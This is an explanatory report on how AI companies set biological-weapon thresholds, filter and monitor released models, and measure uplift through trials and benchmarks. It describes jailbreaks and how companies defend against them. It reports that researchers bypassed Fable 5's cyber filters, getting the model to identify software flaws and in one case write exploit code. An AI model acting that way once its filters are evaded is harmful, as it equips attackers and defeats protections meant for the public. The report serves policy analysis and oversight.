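# Releasing AI models that may help make biological weapons: filters and misuse detection instead of withholding

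## Biological thresholds and the choices open to a company

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, including much of the published literature of biology. That knowledge can help people who study disease as well as people who want to cause it. Since May 2025 several companies have released models that, according to the companies' own tests, may help someone make a biological weapon. The companies used filters, monitored for misuse and controlled which accounts could use the models with fewer restrictions, rather than withholding them. Whether these protections are adequate depends on how much the models actually help someone make a weapon and how hard the protections are to get around.

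The companies use written safety policies to decide when such protections are necessary. Each policy describes a biological threshold, the level of ability to help make biological weapons at which the company must strengthen a model's protections.

### What a chatbot could contribute

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, planning, materials and practical laboratory skill. Before introducing its first strong protections, Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) summarises what the company learned from them: the work requires both knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more steps where a project gets stuck. A chatbot cannot supply materials or do the laboratory work, but it can explain a field to a newcomer, put the stages of a project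 in order and suggest why an experiment went wrong. This troubleshooting may matter a good deal, because someone without a supervisor might otherwise give up when an experiment fails.

Specialists disagree about how far a model's advice can replace tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people usually pick up by working beside someone who already has it. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a novice with an excellent written guide will still fail, but if patient advice can replace much of it, the barrier gets lower as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives this disagreement as one reason why the company cannot translate good test scores into a confident estimate of real danger. The company also does not know how skilled an attacker would be, and its testers have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

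Anthropic expects a weapons project to take months and require dozens of questions, so its protections aim to prevent sustained help. They often block widely published facts too, although they are not meant to block all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might instead get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone, and it is less confident in its protections against that kind of attack.

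The same reasoning about obstacles explains why biology comes first. Anthropic used to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one group. By February 2026 it had narrowed its main analysis to chemical and biological weapons, because knowledge can speed up their development far more, whereas access to materials is the bigger obstacle to making radiological or nuclear weapons. It continued to work on nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy. Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones because a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, giving the authorities a chance to notice, while a pathogen that can cause a pandemic spreads without further effort from the attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets similar priorities. OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons but tests biological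 ability first, and it lists nuclear and radiological risks separately as subjects for further research.

The case for prioritising biological risks rests on how bad the worst outcome could be and how hard it is to build defences or get early warning, rather than on a record of frequent attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons and that casualties have been limited.

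### Uplift and the two kinds of attacker

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. Anthropic has measured uplift in trials where participants draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group has only the internet, the other also has a model with its safeguards removed, and graders score the plans. The uplift is the model group's average score divided by the internet group's. Anthropic set 2.8 as the threshold for its stronger protections, so if the internet group scored 25 out of 100, the model group would have to score 70 to reach it.

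The choice of baseline affects whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for new kinds of weapon, compares them with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the bar from rising as help from earlier models comes to seem ordinary. However, it also means that a model can cross a threshold while adding little to what other models already offer, and how much a model adds matters a great deal when a company is deciding whether to release it.

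The policies address two kinds of attacker. One is a novice who wants to make a known weapon, where "novice" means a person with some basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Many people have such training, and Anthropic is concerned that large numbers of them could gain access to an unprotected model. It considers this more likely through a flaw in the filters than through theft of the model.

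The other attacker is a skilled or well-funded team that wants to make something new and possibly worse than anything seen so far. Anthropic is thinking of weapons programmes that international treaties forbid but that some actors, according to evidence it considers credible, run in secret. Such a programme would cause a catastrophe only if it tried to make such a weapon, succeeded, and then released it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic thinks each step is plausible but the whole sequence is highly unlikely. Such a team is also harder to guard against, because it has time and money to put into defeating the protections and because many of its questions would resemble those of ordinary advanced research. In February 2026, Anthropic's filters did not yet cover everything such a team might ask. Anthropic doubted that any way of making this risk very low would justify the harm to beneficial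 science.

### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combine measures against misuse with measures against theft of the model. Anthropic first activated them in May 2025, when the trigger was a threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has two thresholds in place of that one, which Anthropic elsewhere abbreviates as CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons). OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical.

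| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | What the company plans or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 trigger (2025) | People with "basic STEM backgrounds", meaning some training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic: CB-1 (2026) | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | Make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | ASL-3 protections or better |
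| Anthropic: CB-2 (2026) | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
| OpenAI: High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards against misuse before release; security controls |
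| OpenAI: Critical | An expert; or no one, if the model can run the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, with equipment attached, complete the whole production cycle without human intervention | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

CB-1 and High are close, but CB-2 and Critical differ more than their places in the table suggest. For Critical, OpenAI asks whether a model can enable an expert, whereas for CB-2 Anthropic asks whether it can stand in for a rare one. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The weapon would have to threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

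Anthropic arrived at this wording in stages. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". On a plain reading, the revision raised the level of ability required. A model that greatly helps a capable team but cannot replace the missing specialist does not meet the current CB-2 threshold. The required scale of harm may have fallen slightly, since in February Anthropic was still describing damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

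Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a "critical capability level" for biological weapons. Critical levels identify the threats that call for its most rigorous governance and mitigation, and it applies some protections before a model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

The wording leaves the companies a lot of room. "Significantly help" and "meaningful" assistance are not quantities, and Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a line. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards without being sure they were needed. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the need for it. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, while admitting in the product's safety document, *ChatGPT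 Agent System Card* (2025), that it had no definitive evidence of the ability in question. A company's decision to treat a model as over a threshold therefore does not prove that the model is dangerous, and a finding that a model is still below one is also a judgement by the company that wants to sell it.

### What a company can do at a threshold

A company that judges its model to be below the threshold can release it under its usual rules, with the model trained to refuse harmful requests. A company that has adopted stronger protections may also return to this option later. Anthropic said in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might go back to the older protections if further study showed that they were enough.

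AI companies' policies have allowed them to release models above the threshold with protections. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy such a model once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. OpenAI permits the release of a High model when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The protections include filters that work during a conversation, slower and more thorough checks afterwards (offline monitoring), and action against accounts that break the rules. Most of these leave the model's knowledge intact. Anthropic has also tried to reduce that knowledge by removing some material from the training data, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker who stole the model could plausibly restore it with further training.

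Trusted access means giving vetted users a model with fewer biological restrictions. A company can use it alongside a public release, so that the public gets the filtered version and a vaccine laboratory gets one that answers more freely. It can also release the model only to vetted users, which is a form of withholding because the public gets no version.

Delay gives a company time to build protections or test the model further. OpenAI's framework requires delay until the safeguards for a High model are sufficient, but OpenAI itself decides when they are. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

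Anthropic's present commitments to delay are narrower. They apply if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Both cover only "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to the automation of research and not to biology, so crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself trigger either commitment. Anthropic keeps the commitments narrow because, it argues, the least careful developers will set the pace if careful ones stop while others go on. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but leaves that decision to itself.

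The last option is never to release the model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names a level of biological ability at which a model must stay unreleased permanently, and OpenAI's halt at Critical lasts only until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Permanent withholding would keep the model from attackers who depend on public access, but also from all scientists and physicians, and it would not affect models from other developers. The opposite extreme is to release an open-weight model, which means publishing its parameters. Anyone can then run a copy without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

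A company that releases a model with protections can use a classifier, or filter, which is a separate automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden area and can block it. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how manufacturers make a vaccine. The question touches on dual-use research, meaning research that is useful both for legitimate science and for making weapons. Vaccines fall in this category because some of the knowledge behind them is also knowledge about dangerous microbes. The classifier should let the student's question through. Blocking it would be a false positive, and Anthropic considers some of these inevitable. Some services soften the effect with a fallback, which sends the blocked question to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

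A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give answers that its protections are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work for only one question or make the answer worse. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a forbidden area. Anthropic has built its defences mainly against universal jailbreaks, because a novice who needs dozens of reliable answers over several months would get little from a trick that works once.

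## What the companies did at each release

Anthropic released its first model with the stronger biological protections in May 2025, and OpenAI had released two such models by August. Both companies publish a safety document, usually called a system card, with each major model. In it, they explain how they rated the model, which protections they added and who could use it.

| Date | Model | The company's judgement on biology | Who could use it |
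|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | The public, with filters |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution | The public, with filters |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Slower "thinking" model treated as High, as a precaution | The public, with filters |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Protected as if it had reached CB-1; below CB-2 | Selected cybersecurity partners |
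| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, with less confidence | The public, with most biology questions sent to an older model |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Same underlying model as Fable 5 | Vetted partners |

### The precautionary releases of 2025

Anthropic began building the protections before it had a model that clearly needed them. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to be released under the older rules, but it had improved on tests that stand in for parts of weapons work. Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined whether they were required. It wanted them ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to need some practice with them.

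The tests of Claude Opus 4 gave some support to this decision. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and a few outside testers told Anthropic that it performed in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 made smaller gains and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the stricter protections of the next level, ASL-4.

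At first, the new classifiers for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. Anthropic backed them up with offline monitoring and payments to researchers who reported universal jailbreaks. It also watched public forums and black markets where people might share jailbreaks, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new one. Anthropic could exempt organisations it had vetted from some of the blocking. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how much data could leave its systems and required a second person to authorise some actions. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these measures in place but warned that their first version would almost certainly have flaws. Testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic had identified fixes for them.

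In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI saw only a small improvement over its earlier models, but it thought those models were already "on the cusp" of High. It reasoned that a series of small gains could push a model past the threshold even if no single gain looked important. This approach is sensible because a company that compares each model only with the last one might never find a reason to act.

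Outside testers reported mixed results. A team from SecureBio thought the agent performed at about the level of OpenAI's earlier model o3, but better on tasks where it could find and combine information from many sources. The team thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Specialists from another organisation, Signature Science, tested whether the agent could help design a new threat and rated none of their sessions as Critical.

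OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed practical instructions on dual-use subjects. Those subjects included some work on vaccines and medicines, so the public version withheld help that legitimate researchers might want. Automated monitors checked all of the agent's traffic. OpenAI could ban users who sought help with a weapon and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It was also building a trusted access programme for customers in biodefence and the life sciences. While planning these measures, OpenAI consulted outside experts, who warned that someone who already has expertise might use the model to make a known threat. OpenAI's High threshold did not cover that danger, but the company addressed it before the launch.

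OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found these safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of that report. OpenAI acknowledged that somebody might discover a universal jailbreak after the launch, but argued that one would be hard to find, that people who kept looking might lose their accounts, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. It also acknowledged that a user might piece together dangerous information from answers that each looked harmless, and that trusted access would be only as safe as the customers who had it. It judged all these risks small enough to accept.

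OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later. GPT-5 combines a fast model with a slower one that reasons at length before it answers, and a router sends each question to one or the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated the slower model as High and repeated almost word for word the explanation the company had given for the agent. OpenAI had previously trained its models either to answer risky questions or to refuse them. It now thought this suited biology badly, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not, so it trained GPT-5 instead to give as much help as is safe, which can mean explaining a subject only in outline.

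Anthropic had adopted the newer protections for Opus 4 as a precaution and left open a return to the older ones, but by June 2026 it was running its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent leading models.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained a broad promise, which Anthropic described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. If a model became too dangerous for Anthropic's existing protections, the company would have to stop until it had better ones. The first edition of the policy, from September 2023, was built on conditional rules like this. Anthropic hoped these rules would force its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for every launch, and that other companies would copy them.

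Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise with the narrower commitments to delay, which depend largely on what competitors are doing. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote of adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" and gave three reasons for the change, but did not mention a pledge to pause.

One reason was that the thresholds had proved much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected, and biology was its example. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic could deal with this uncertainty on its own by adding filters, but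 it found that uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments to require safeguards from everyone, but governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. But Anthropic counted some successes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, some companies had introduced filters like its own, and California, New York and the European Union had started to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

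The last reason was that Anthropic doubted it could introduce the protections for higher levels alone and at a reasonable cost, as it had with ASL-3. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of having them.

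The new policy left the biological filters in place on every model that had them, and Anthropic regarded them as one of the old policy's successes. But Anthropic had given up its general promise to stop if a future model's abilities outran the available protections. In 2025 it had applied the stronger protections because it could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the line, while in 2026 the same difficulty became part of the case for loosening the rules. The two positions are compatible if filters are a small burden and a halt is a large one, since weak evidence can justify a small burden more easily than a large one. But uncertainty about a model no longer counts in favour of every precaution, however burdensome.

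Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It now publishes its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it sets nonbinding public safety goals and promises to grade itself against them. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Its models at the time did not yet require that review, although Anthropic was running pilots.

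### Claude Mythos Preview

On the day it published the new policy, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the new rules. The model had looked so capable during training that Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had not run such a check before any earlier internal release.

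The tests then showed a large jump in hacking ability. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners, including companies that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic later extended this programme, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without releasing the model to the public.

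Biological risk was not why Anthropic limited the model to partners. In the April card, it judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It thought the model was too weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at choosing between hypotheses to reach CB-2. It could not be confident either way about known weapons, so it gave the partners' version its usual protections and new classifiers that covered more material and were harder to get around.

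Anthropic also noted that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had not required it to withhold the model. This is some evidence that a company without a binding pledge may still hold back a product it could sell. However, Anthropic could also have released the model under the same policy.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It did so on 9 June 2026 by releasing one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had new filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, had some of those filters removed.

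Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models expresses more concern about biological risk than the April card did. It calls the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons "low but still not negligible", where the April card called it "very low". The company again applied the protections for CB-1 because the model could give specific, usable advice that might save even experts a lot of time.

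On novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. The model was poor at generating ideas without direction and at recovering from serious mistakes, so it could not replace most of the world's leading specialists, though Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace them in a few areas. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could probably help a well-funded team of experts develop a new biological weapon faster and materially improve their chances of success.

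Anthropic raised the CB-2 threshold in May, so the June rating used a higher bar than the April one. Under the earlier definition, significant help to a capable team could be enough. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to meeting that definition, but may not fully meet it because Anthropic did not state how destructive the resulting weapon might be. Someone who compared only the two ratings would underestimate how much Anthropic believed had changed.

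Anthropic did not base its decision about how much protection to add on the rating alone. Its older classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions related to weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because it worried that well-resourced attackers might use the model for dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific work. It gave the example of a gene therapy task in which Mythos 5 outperformed specialised software at predicting how changes to a virus's shell would affect its assembly, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

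The new classifiers therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic's own apps did this automatically and notified the user. For developers using the model through their own software, the system blocked the request and gave a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. Opus 4.8 could still answer ordinary biology questions, so the public had roughly the same help in these subjects as before the launch, without the new model's added ability.

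Anthropic said it made the filters broad because more precise ones would have taken longer to build, and it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. It accepted that the filters would block many harmless questions. Early data suggested that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback on any subject, but a working biologist would have triggered the biology filter much more often than that. Anthropic later revised the biology filter.

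Cybersecurity partners received a version without the cyber filters. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life-science researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters. It also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

None of this would stop someone who stole the model. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. It had no indication that such states were making this a priority, and it did not consider the danger greater than for other models on the market. Overall, it estimated that the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons was low but higher than for any of its previous models, "with significant uncertainty".

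### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 after it had been available for three days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, which barred Anthropic from offering them to foreign nationals anywhere. TechRadar reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

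The cause was a problem with the cybersecurity filters, unrelated to biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing, and in one case the model wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same, and that the method had not exposed any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in more than 99% of cases but produced more false positives in ordinary programming work.

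Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic also promised government partners early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas important to national security, so that the partners could test the safeguards before a broad release.

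Anthropic could withdraw the model from every user at once because it ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It could not have done this with an open-weight model. The suspension shows that a government can act on a single report of a bypass, even when the developer considers the bypass minor. Anthropic suspended the model only under outside pressure and did not think the report justified a shutdown.

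### Whether any company has held a model back over biology

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, called only "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for programming, long tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Anthropic did not mention biology in this explanation.

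In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz speculated about why Anthropic withheld Model 2: the company might have specialised it for internal work, might consider it too dangerous to release, or might worry about helping competitors advance. On the available evidence, Model 2 is not an example of a model withheld because of biological risk.

Anthropic came closer to withholding with the Mythos models. In June, it kept the full biological abilities of Mythos 5 from the public and gave concern about biological weapons as a reason. It used the same arrangement on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a public version that cannot perform certain biological and cybersecurity tasks and a less restricted version of the same model.

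*Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later release, which went to vetted organisations through Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic explained that the model was highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology research and could therefore do harm as well as good. Biology was thus one of two stated reasons for limiting access, and Anthropic did not say whether it would have been enough by itself. In these cases, the possibility that a model might contribute to a biological weapon never led Anthropic to withhold it from all outside users.

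### The limits of the companies' accounts

System cards are good evidence of what a company decided and the reasons it was willing to give in public, but weaker evidence of how much danger remains. Anthropic attaches no number to ratings such as "low", and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* "catastrophic" generally refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. The framework it maintains for regulators uses a far broader definition, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths. A "low" rating under the first definition could therefore be correct even if a smaller but still terrible attack were considerably more likely.

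The cards also cannot show that the protections work. Both companies leave out some details, partly because these might help an attacker, so outsiders cannot fully check their reasoning. The tests in a card cover only the attacks tried before launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but only further attempts to break the finished product could reveal how many other weaknesses remained.

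## Evidence that the models can help make biological weapons

No company or university can run the most direct test, which would be to give people a model and see whether they build a weapon. Researchers instead watch novices do harmless laboratory work, give the models exam questions, ask specialists to judge the answers, and have people write plans. Each method leaves out part of what an attacker would have to do, and the results do not all agree.

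### Plans on paper

In Anthropic's two-day planning trial, the internet group averaged 25% on a rubric marked by Deloitte, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, with a margin of 13 points either way. Anthropic gives the uplift as 2.53 times, below its threshold of 2.8.

The average fell short of the threshold, but the threshold was within the range of uncertainty. If the internet group's score stays at 25%, a score of 50% with the model means an uplift of 2.0 and a score of 76% means 3.0, while reaching the threshold takes 70%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the internet group's score is also an estimate. Anthropic could not say from these numbers that Opus 4 was over the threshold or that it was safely under it, so "could not rule out" was a fair description.

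The same calculation gave a clearer result for Claude Sonnet 4. Its users averaged 42%, with a margin of 11 points, which puts the uplift between about 1.2 and 2.1. Anthropic's own figure is 1.70, slightly above the 1.53 it had measured for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

All the participants who used Opus 4 still made critical failures in their plans, and a mark of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. A rubric gives credit for each correct part, but a real project can fail because of one wrong part. If a project has 14 necessary parts and a planner has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the whole plan will be right only about 23% of the time. However, a real attacker could ask the model what went wrong after a failure, which a test of written plans does not capture. The score could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

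The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller planning trial before it released its model Beam, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus and could use only the model assigned to them, either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from another developer. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory. Reflection warns that the results are not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans experimentally.

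Reflection compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet, because it wanted to know whether Beam would add to the help already available. That is a reasonable question for a company deciding on a release. But a model could do no better than Kimi K3 and still help a novice far more than a search engine would, so a finding that Beam adds nothing would be weak evidence about how dangerous the two models are together.

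### Work in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of hands-on work, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

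The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that two or three of them doing better or worse could have changed which group had the higher success rate, so the result does not show that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues calculate a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances of success by three quarters and with the models more than doubling them.

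The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, a difference that would have been easy to detect. Success was much rarer than that, and at the actual rates they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds from 6.6% would raise the success rate to about 12%, or nine or ten people in a group of 77. The null result is therefore fair evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling, which would still matter a great deal if many people tried.

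On finer measures, people who had the models did slightly better. They were more likely to grow cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards because the main one had so little statistical power, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance. The range can't be compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, because it is based on completed laboratory tasks, whereas the threshold is based on marks for a written plan.

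The trial was partly easier than a real project, because the laboratory and materials were already in place and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one continuous piece of work. It was also partly harder, because participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only four hours of training in how to use the models. Two in five of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that nobody yet knows whether such randomised trials overstate or understate what would happen outside them.

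Specialists had expected a bigger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet and 27% with models. The forecasters were too optimistic about novices in general and expected the models to make much more difference than anyone could detect. These errors are a warning to companies, which now rely heavily on expert judgement for their newest models.

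There is little other laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a test substance, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies as rare, and as very small or short. As of November 2026, Reflection was in the early stages of its own laboratory trials, and the public evidence on novices doing laboratory work still came from studies of 2025 models.

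GovAI proposes running such trials about every six months, independently of model launches, so that researchers can check how useful the quicker tests are. It considers a shortage of skilled people a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Examination questions and computer tasks

Models do far better on test questions than novices do in the lab. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, asks about practical problems in virology, often with an image to interpret. Human experts score 22.1%. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the version of the test that Anthropic uses.

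Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 39.7%, well above the experts, and Anthropic still released it under its older protections. A score that high therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic still publishes the result, but only to show the trend. The table lists it with other results from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

| Test | Best model under the older protections | Best model under ASL-3 | Point of comparison |
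|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | 42% (Sonnet 4) | 63% (Opus 4) | Uplift of 2.8 times, about 70% |
| Virology questions with images | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | Experts: 22.1% |
| Long virology task, first | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | Threshold: 0.8 |
| Long virology task, second | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | Threshold: 0.8 |

Tests like these can rule danger out more easily than they can establish it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to guide anyone through months of work, but one that answers them well might still fail at something the test does not cover. The leading models now all pass, so the questions no longer separate models that could help a novice finish the work from those that could not. The long virology tasks in the table, which require a model to work through a whole design, still put the two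 groups on different sides of the threshold, but they do not measure how far above it a newer model is.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can get these good answers out of a model. Participants worked on eight groups of biology problems that could be solved at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with models and without. Another 47 could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

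On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices using models beat the experts. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not show that the models made novices as capable as experts. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. A more skilful user would presumably have got more out of the models, so trials with beginners may understate how much they could help a practised attacker. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, although most were using models that predated the stronger filters.

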